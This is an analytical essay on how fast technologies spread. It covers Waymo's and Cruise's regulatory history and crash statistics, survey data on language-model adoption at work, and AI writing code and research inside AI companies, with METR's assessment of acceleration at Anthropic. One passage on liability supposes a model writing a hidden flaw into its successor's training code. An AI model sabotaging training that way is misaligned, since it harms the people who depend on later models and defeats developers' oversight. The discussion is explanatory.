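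The permits probably delayed Waymo by months more often than by years. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, but the company still needed the commission's approval for San Diego and did not expect its first riders there until mid-2026. Waymo had, however, held a permit for driverless tests in California since autumn 2018, according to *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (Billington, 2018). The permit covered parts of five towns south of San Francisco, and executives quoted by Automotive Fleet said they would expand "as we gain confidence and experience". Waymo's published figures show no driverless miles in San Francisco itself until 2022.

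Arizona required little more than a written statement that the cars complied with the law. Even there, Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020, compared with 20.9 million in 2024. So something other than permits was holding the company back.

Cost partly explains the slow spread. In 2021 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which is a lot for a taxi. Waymo also has to map each new area in detail and test there before it carries passengers. In 2025 only 13% of American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would trust a self-driving vehicle. But Waymo sells half a million rides a week, so it evidently has enough willing passengers for its present fleet. Distrust probably matters more when it leads residents and city officials to ask regulators to slow the rollout.

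### Cruise loses its permit

San Francisco officials had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting driverless taxis expand in the city, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Later that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reports.

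On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. The DMV says that when Cruise met officials the next day, the video they saw ended at the first stop, and the company did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that nobody had then pointed out what was missing.

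The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information, but it still let the company test cars with a safety driver. The order applied only in California, but within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). Cruise later admitted giving a false report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

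### California bars Waymo from freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025. After its cars drove into active freeway construction zones on 18 May 2026, the company restricted freeway driving and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. On 5 November, despite these corrections, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

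The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company nevertheless paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

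On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, which covered its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had earlier taken cars off the road over a blackout in San Francisco, flooded streets and a failure to recognise school buses.

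The freeway ban is a safety rule, but it is a poor example of friction because the cars were failing at part of the job. They were still allowed on city streets, where they performed much better. This restriction is more precise than the 1973 ban on supersonic flight.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares the crash record of its cars over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of human drivers. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes, about 32%, that people do not report to the police.

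Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

For an earlier period, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS read the companies' accounts of each incident and kept the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
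|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |

How much safer Waymo's cars are than human drivers depends heavily on the estimate of the human crash rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's analysis puts that rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. IIHS also used a much larger urban area, where driving is probably easier than in the districts Waymo serves. Using the IIHS figures, Waymo still had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. Without the adjustment, the reduction in Waymo's overall result falls from 82%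 to about 74%. So the cars are very probably safer than the average driver on these streets, though the margin is uncertain.

Other limits of the comparison matter more. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because at the rate IIHS found, human drivers would have had only about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The IIHS study also relies on mileage that Waymo chose to publish, and no other company publishes enough for the same test.

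Neither comparison covers freeways or counts dangerous driving that hurts nobody. A car that enters a construction zone and misses the workers adds nothing to the crash rate. The DMV could therefore be right about the freeways even if Waymo's figures for city streets are accurate.

### Did the safer company win?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber. They find that market success was "strongly correlated with safety" and think safety partly caused it. Waymo was the most cautious of the four and now leads the American market. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber gave up its driverless unit in 2020. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing on its customers, faced lawsuits.

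Four companies are too few to show much, and Waymo had an early start and a very rich parent company. GM (2024) attributed its decision on Cruise to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention safety. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. But those reasons do not rule out safety as a factor. A company losing a billion dollars or more a year cannot easily afford to stop its service for months, and the competition had grown partly because Waymo kept driving while Cruise could not. Tesla fits the claim less well, since it has sold a great many cars with driver-assistance software despite the complaints.

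The claim is probably right about driverless taxis, where an unsafe company can lose its permit. The taxi example provides less evidence about whether customers would punish an unsafe company if no regulator did.

Their other claim, that caution limited each round of learning, fits the early years best. Waymo's annual driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to about 40 million in 2024, nearly fivefold a year. In the second quarter of 2026, it drove around 50 million miles, about as many as in all the years through 2024. Caution kept the first rounds small, but growth was very fast once the cars had a good record.

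### What the delay bought

The delay does seem to have improved safety here. Companies tested for years with a person at the wheel, and they began in small areas when they removed that person. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies put the crash rate of Google's and then Waymo's cars 64% and 55% below that of human drivers, similar to their own figure of 68%. The cars therefore kept roughly the same advantage as they moved into harder places.

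Strict rules in one state were not enough to prevent the fatal crash. Uber refused to get a California test permit in December 2016, and moved its cars to Arizona after the DMV cancelled their registrations. The crash happened there 15 months later, while the safety driver was not watching the road. Waymo tested under the same light rules in Arizona without killing anyone, so a company's own caution also mattered.

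Regulators could use the time because they could see what was going wrong. Crashes happen in the street, in front of witnesses and cameras, and companies must report them. Even so, the DMV needed another agency to tell it about the dragging. Blame is also fairly clear, since one company usually runs both the car and its software. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that police can cite the cars for traffic violations under California's new rules. The DMV could then stop Cruise in a day or bar Waymo only from freeways. A language model used in an office has no such licence for a regulator to suspend, and its mistakes may leave no visible damage.

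Finally, each car can hurt only the people near it, so regulators could learn from one bad collision before thousands followed. Shared software weakens this protection, because every Waymo car runs much the same code. Three cars made the same mistake at the same construction site. A fault that appeared everywhere at once would be far harder to contain.

Delaying driverless cars can also lead to more injuries. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. By Waymo's figures, its cars now prevent about 12 injury crashes a week. This is a good argument against delaying cars that already drive more safely than people, but it does not justify allowing them on freeways before they can recognise a closed lane.

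## Language models in ordinary work: fast uptake, uneven depth

Anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT the day OpenAI released it in November 2022, whereas Waymo needs permits and detailed maps before it can carry passengers in a new city. Language models, which write text or code in response to typed requests, run on devices people already own. They are also useful to their first user, unlike the videophone, which needed other subscribers. Many people started using language models quickly, but estimates of how far the models have entered ordinary work depend on whether researchers count people, firms or working hours.

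### People, firms and hours

The US figures for people and hours come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports the share who use generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images, audio or video. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the results for work. The figures for firms come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the answers.

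| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | 44.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 61.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) |
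| Share of working hours in which people used generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |

Narayanan and Kapoor based part of their case on an early result from the same survey. In August 2024, about 40% of adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The closest current figures are 62% of adults and 6.3% of working hours. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed their questions about time after August 2024 and have since revised that quarter's share of users to 44.6%.

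Counting everyone who uses AI at work includes many people who use it infrequently. In February 2026, Gallup found that half of American employees used AI at work, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

Adoption estimates also depend a good deal on definitions. Stanford HAI's annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026*, puts the "population-level adoption" of generative AI at 53% within three years, a figure from the Real-Time Population Survey of working-age Americans. The same chapter cites a Microsoft estimate of only 28.3% for the United States in late 2025, compared with 64% for the United Arab Emirates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think the rate is probably still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

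Bick, Blandin and Deming found that by late 2024 generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did after their first mass-market products, though at work it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison leaves out how many hours people used each technology and how much a computer cost. Both points are fair, but the low price of a chatbot is also a good reason to expect it to keep spreading.

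### Why estimates for firms range from 25% to 88%

In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new question. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.2%.

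Other surveys give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. TechInformed reports that another survey of executives implies that 78% of the American labour force works at a firm that has adopted it. The AI Index, citing a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, puts adoption at 88% of organisations worldwide.

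Part of the explanation is that most firms are small. In a hypothetical town, nine firms have five employees each and a tenth has 55. If only the largest uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 55% of workers have an employer that uses it. The pattern is milder in Census data, where about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% to 23% of firms with fewer than 20.

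Firm size explains only part of the gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted firms by employment, the adoption rate rose only from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap probably comes from looser survey questions and from executives who want to appear up to date. The Census figures are the better guide to how many firms use AI because the sample is far larger and represents small firms properly.

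Firms that use AI mostly use it narrowly. According to the working paper, 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were even less common. In 2025, about two thirds of the organisations in the McKinsey survey had no agents even in the functions where agents were most common.

Even so, firms have at least roughly met their own short-term forecasts for AI use, whereas the Picturephone reached about 1% of its forecast. In the winter of 2025–26, about 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and 21.5% were using it in July. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it.

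In a standard model of diffusion, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and the odds of adoption, *s*/(1 − *s*) for a share *s* of firms, grow by the same factor each year. The odds for American firms rose from 0.21 to 0.33 between November 2025 and November 2026, a factor of about 1.6. At that rate, half of them would use AI by around the spring of 2029, and 90% by about the end of 2033. One year of data is a weak basis for this projection, and some small firms may never have much use for AI.

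### How much of the working day

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates hours of AI use by asking workers on how many days they used AI and roughly how long they used it on those days. The answers are ranges, such as one to four hours, and the paper takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals consistent with them.

If the 39.2% of workers who used AI in the past week account for all of the 6.3% of working hours spent using AI, they used it for about 16% of their time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Most of the growth since late 2024 has come from new users. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that average hours per user at work had stayed roughly flat. Workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of all working hours, which implies that an hour of use saves about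 21 minutes. This figure is less reliable than the others because people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

The same paper has a simple model of how use adds up across the economy. Let *ω* be a task's share of all work, *a* the share of the people doing it who use AI for it, and *g* the amount by which AI raises their productivity. The gain for the whole economy is then the sum, over all tasks, of

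*ω* × *a* × *g*

Suppose a task makes up 10% of all work, 30% of the people who do it use AI, and those people become 25% more productive. The economy gains 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.75%. Doubling either the number of users or the benefit to each user would double the gain.

Low adoption within tasks keeps AI's total effect small, even where it helps individual users a lot. Consistent with this, nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

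### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only about one in six. No task has a usage rate above 70%.

AI use varies widely between occupations. About 81% of computer programmers and 80% of chief executives use AI for work, compared with 10% of licensed practical nurses and 8% of receptionists. Use also varies among people who do the same task. Even for the task with the highest rate of AI use, reading documents to gather technical information, nearly four in ten of the people who do it do not use AI.

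AI's capabilities explain only part of the differences in adoption between occupations. Economists have built several scores that predict which jobs AI could help with, and these account for between 5% and 53% of the differences. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or weak computer skills. Workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs use it more. The scores may be inaccurate measures of what AI can do, so obstacles to adoption may not account for all of the unexplained difference.

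AI developers also classify their users' conversations and publish the results. Computing and mathematics made up close to 40% of the use of Anthropic's Claude throughout 2025, according to the AI Index. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that 69% of messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work.

These logs are large, but they exclude people who do not use AI and usually omit the user's job. Bick and colleagues found that the missing job information distorts the results. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes editing documents. Most of the other users were probably editing as part of another task, such as writing a legal brief or a research report.

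### What still slows use

In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker uses AI for a task when the gain outweighs the difficulty of adopting it. That difficulty can come from the task, which may involve confidential data, or from the worker, who may not know how to use the software. A better AI model raises the gain, and one that is easier to use may reduce the worker's difficulty, but neither changes a rule against uploading patients' records.

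Learning to use AI seems to get easier with experience. People who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and people whose jobs include one task that suits AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. If people learn from their first use how to find others, adoption will deepen over time even if the models don't improve.

Another obstacle is harder to remove, which is that much of what an experienced employee knows is not written down. An insurance clerk may know which garages inflate their bills, but a language model cannot take this into account until somebody tells it, and the clerk may not think to do so. This is also hard to measure, because people can hardly list in a survey what they have never put into words.

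Firms may also need to reorganise before they gain much, as factory owners did with electric motors. If a company drafts its contracts in an hour instead of a day, but its lawyers still take a week to approve them, customers will barely notice.

Liability and licensing matter most in professions that can hurt people. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's wrong suggestion is still responsible for the patient. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that doctors in a 2026 American Medical Association survey ranked clear rules on liability first among the regulatory steps that would increase their use of AI. OpenAI's terms forbid "tailored advice" on medical matters unless a licensed professional is involved, KEYT reports.

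Unreliable output is a technical fault rather than adoption friction, but it makes the other obstacles worse. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) describes a test in which a doctor asked a chatbot how to treat a urinary infection and deliberately left out that the patient was pregnant. The chatbot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus. The doctor worked for a company that sells medical reference tools, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. But a user who has to check every answer saves time only if checking is quicker than doing the task, which is usually the case for a letter but often not for a diagnosis.

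### Software and health care

Software has few of these obstacles. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude converted the old version's code, about 535,000 lines, in 11 days, at a rate of nearly 50,000 lines a day.

A programmer can run automated tests on new code within minutes and undo a change that fails. The code is already written down, and a project's owner can usually adopt the result without asking a regulator or an insurer. Bun was also an unusually willing adopter, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought it in late 2025. Most programmers use AI much less intensively. In computing and mathematical jobs, workers used generative AI in about 15% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 9% in late 2024.

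In November 2026 about 25% of American health care and social assistance firms used AI, almost exactly the national rate. In the AMA survey 81% of doctors used AI professionally, more than twice the share in 2023. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. No worker reported using AI for the ten tasks at the bottom of Bick and colleagues' ranking. Five of those tasks were medical, such as collecting specimens from patients, which a language model cannot physically do.

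### Dourado's argument about the largest sectors

Eli Dourado, who co-authored the 2016 paper against the supersonic ban, argued in 2023 that AI might do little for economic growth because rules and politics held back housing, energy, transport and health care more than a lack of technology did. Land-use rules limit the number of houses, however good architects' software becomes. In health care, he pointed to clinical trials, whose cost had risen from about $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of problems within the industry.

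Dourado expected AI to transform the production of media, but put that market at only about 2% of the world economy. He also recalled watching an online video in the late 1990s, at roughly one frame a second, and deciding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he thought he would have been right to predict that it would add little to economic growth.

The adoption figures do not refute him, because he was writing about output, not use. A hospital can use AI for all its notes and still wait years for a new drug. The reports from executives who saw no effect on productivity are consistent with his view, although three years is a short time to judge it.

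His argument looks weaker on the size of the market, because AI has proved useful for far more than media, including programming, research and much office work. The AI Futures Project also replies to this kind of argument that very capable AI could help governments cut the red tape. That is possible, but residents who block new houses often understand the rules and want to keep them.

### Who sets the pace

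Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, often for good reason. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

The AI Futures Project replies that the case for slow adoption draws on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted the sepsis tool had to approve it, pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion by typing a question. The group's main evidence was a study in which, it wrote, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

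That figure appears to come from a poll of just over 100 doctors that the American Hospital Association described in October 2024. It found that 76% of respondents relied on general-purpose language models for clinical decisions. Because only doctors who already used such models could take part, the poll is almost no help in estimating the share of all doctors who did.

Better surveys from the period give much lower rates. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* found that one fifth of 1,006 British general practitioners had used AI in their clinical work in early 2024. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* found a rate of 25% a year later. About a quarter of those users, or roughly 7% of all the doctors surveyed, asked for possible diagnoses. Neither sample was random, and American doctors may have moved faster, but the true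 figure for 2024 was very probably far below 76%.

The evidence is much stronger for the broader claim that workers started using AI before their employers decided anything about it. In the 2025 survey, 85% of the British doctors said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, and 95% had received no training in it. Only 3% said their employer had forbidden it, so most of those who used it were probably not breaking a rule. The Census Bureau's working paper found a similar pattern in American firms, where workers sometimes used AI even though the firm had not formally adopted it.

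Unapproved use matters for safety as well as speed. When a hospital takes two years to approve a tool, somebody may at least test it during that time. But if its doctors are already using a chatbot on their own, the delay postpones testing and training without postponing use.

The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that its adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be. The share of American adults who use generative AI has risen in every quarter since. Intensity of use has been less steady. In computing jobs, the share of work hours spent using AI fell from 12% to under 10% during the second half of 2025, then reached 15%, although a small sample could explain some of this variation.

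Its other objection is that hours are a poor measure of importance. Most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could take a major policy from a chatbot in a single session. This is a good point about influence but a weaker one about productivity, because saving a lot of working time generally requires using AI for a lot of work.

On the whole, the data support the AI Futures Project about individuals and Narayanan and Kapoor about organisations. People took up chatbots very quickly, often without waiting for permission, while most firms still use AI in a few functions or not at all. But organisations may not stay slow for long. The share of working hours that involve AI grew by about half in a year and a half. If that growth continued, the share would double about every two and a half years and reach a quarter of all working hours around 2031.

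### Two accounts from 2026

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, thinks AI adoption has been ordinary so far. In a talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) described adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype leads some people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to use. He accepts that AI tools are already useful for historical research.

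Vinsel's account fits the evidence that experience with one task leads to use in others, and that people in the same job differ so much. But it explains how people decide, which can happen quickly or slowly. People can learn about a chatbot by trying it free for five minutes, which was never possible with a light aircraft.

After several weeks away for his wedding, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that AI was still "a rounding error in everyday life". In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to take about 50 years to spread through society. But he thinks it already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity to knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the American economy.

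He was mostly writing about AI's benefits when he used the phrase "rounding error". If the phrase refers to use, surveys contradict it, since 55% of working-age Americans use generative AI outside their jobs. He compares AI with the industrial revolutions, which gave ordinary families cheaper clothes, indoor plumbing and better lighting, whereas many people get little more from AI than an improved search engine. His claim about knowledge work goes further than the data support. Even in computing jobs, people worked without generative AI for about 85% of their hours in the spring of 2026.

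Lambert also worries that a technology which mainly helps people who are already doing well will provoke a political backlash, and that AI could stall as American nuclear power did. The comparison is a reason not to project the current growth too far ahead, because nuclear construction also grew quickly for well over a decade before changing rules, rising costs and weaker demand stopped it.

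## AI inside the companies that build it

A company that builds a language model faces few of the obstacles that slow its customers in using it. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company's staff contributed in September 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the 15% of hours in which American computing workers used generative AI, but Anthropic clearly uses AI far more heavily than most employers of programmers.

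### Which obstacles disappear

| Obstacle | An earlier case | For a developer using its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The Picturephone's monthly fee | No fee, but the model needs chips that could serve customers |
| Sales | Concorde, which two airlines bought | None |
| Trust | Driverless cars | Small, because staff can test the model themselves |
| Licensing | Reactors, driverless taxis | No licence needed |
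| Liability | Light aircraft | Remains for harm to outsiders |
| Retraining | Pilots, factory workers | Small, because many of the staff are programmers |
| Network effects | The videophone | None, because the model is useful to its first user |

An AI company is its own customer and largely sets its own safety rules, as the US Navy did with its reactors. It can also give its staff a model as soon as the model is good enough to help. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) had not written any code for about five months.

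OpenAI's researchers similarly use the model GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from fixing training systems to running experiments, according to The Decoder. Sol also carried out the last phase of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague request.

Liability is the main legal obstacle that remains. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants AI companies to stay responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. But a lawsuit needs a victim who can show what went wrong. If a model writes a hidden flaw into its successor's training code, nobody can sue until the flaw has hurt someone. A large enough disaster would also cost more than the company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the worst harms less than it deters ordinary ones.

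### What still slows the work

Most of the remaining obstacles are in the research itself. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that an engineer with AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but running it still takes chips, electricity and clean data. Faster programming therefore lengthens the queue for chips.

Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent programming and five spent running experiments and checking the results. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, the project takes about 5.6 days, so the team works 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if the programming took no time, the team would only double its speed.

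Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers really work. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader pointed out in a comment on his post that if programming took half the time and code had to grow in step with everything else, the amount of code could only double, even if programming took no time at all. Anthropic's engineers have increased theirs by much more than that, so they are probably writing a lot of code that was not worth writing before.

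Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A version of Claude already reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. That is useful, but a model may well miss the same kinds of mistakes that it makes.

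Security measures also slow work. A model with access to a company's chips and code can do more research, but it can also do more damage, and so can anyone who takes control of it. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting which employees can use the most advanced systems, and for what purposes. These limits make the model a little less convenient to use, and a company in a hurry can choose to drop them, which it can't do with a shortage of chips.

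### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic has published several measures of Claude's share of its work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

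By the third quarter the increase was more than 45 times, according to the securities filing that Infobae describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A company can get into legal trouble for false statements in such a filing, so the count is probably right. But engineers are very unlikely to have become more than five times as productive in one quarter. The jump suggests that lines of code are becoming a worse measure of productivity as code gets easier to write, although Anthropic may also have changed how it counts.

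The second, more relevant measure is the share of AI research and development that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate's weakness is that it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If those models somewhat overstate Claude's role, the true share is lower, but a constant bias would not produce such a steep rise.

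The third measure is what employees report. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were loosely framed, and METR's own research had shown that people judge such things badly.

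### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into the company from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

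METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That score has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

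*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that a faster increase in training chips does not explain the change. But readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

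The finding that AI progress has lastingly sped up depends on models the public had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump in ability rather than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend. Anyone who judges AI's progress from public products may therefore notice an acceleration months after it starts.

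Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks a doubling of progress implies a much bigger increase in what each researcher gets done. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a simple model. Let *C* be the computing power used to train a model and *M* a multiplier for how efficiently the company uses it. The model's capability then depends on

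*E* = *M* × *C*

The growth rate of *E* is the sum of the growth rates of *M* and *C*. If *M* and *C* used to grow equally fast, each supplied one of two units of growth. To double the total to four units while *C* still supplies one, *M* must supply three, so researchers have to find improvements three times as fast as before. If *C* grew only half as fast as *M*, the figure is 2.5 times.

Researchers find improvements by combining their own labour with experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times to allow for some doubt about AI's contribution, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people work faster, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally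 report about twelve times.

The agreement between ten and twelve is less convincing than it looks, because METR has warned against trusting such self-reports and the figure of ten depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. But if chips and experiments are still holding research back, and progress has doubled anyway, researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done.

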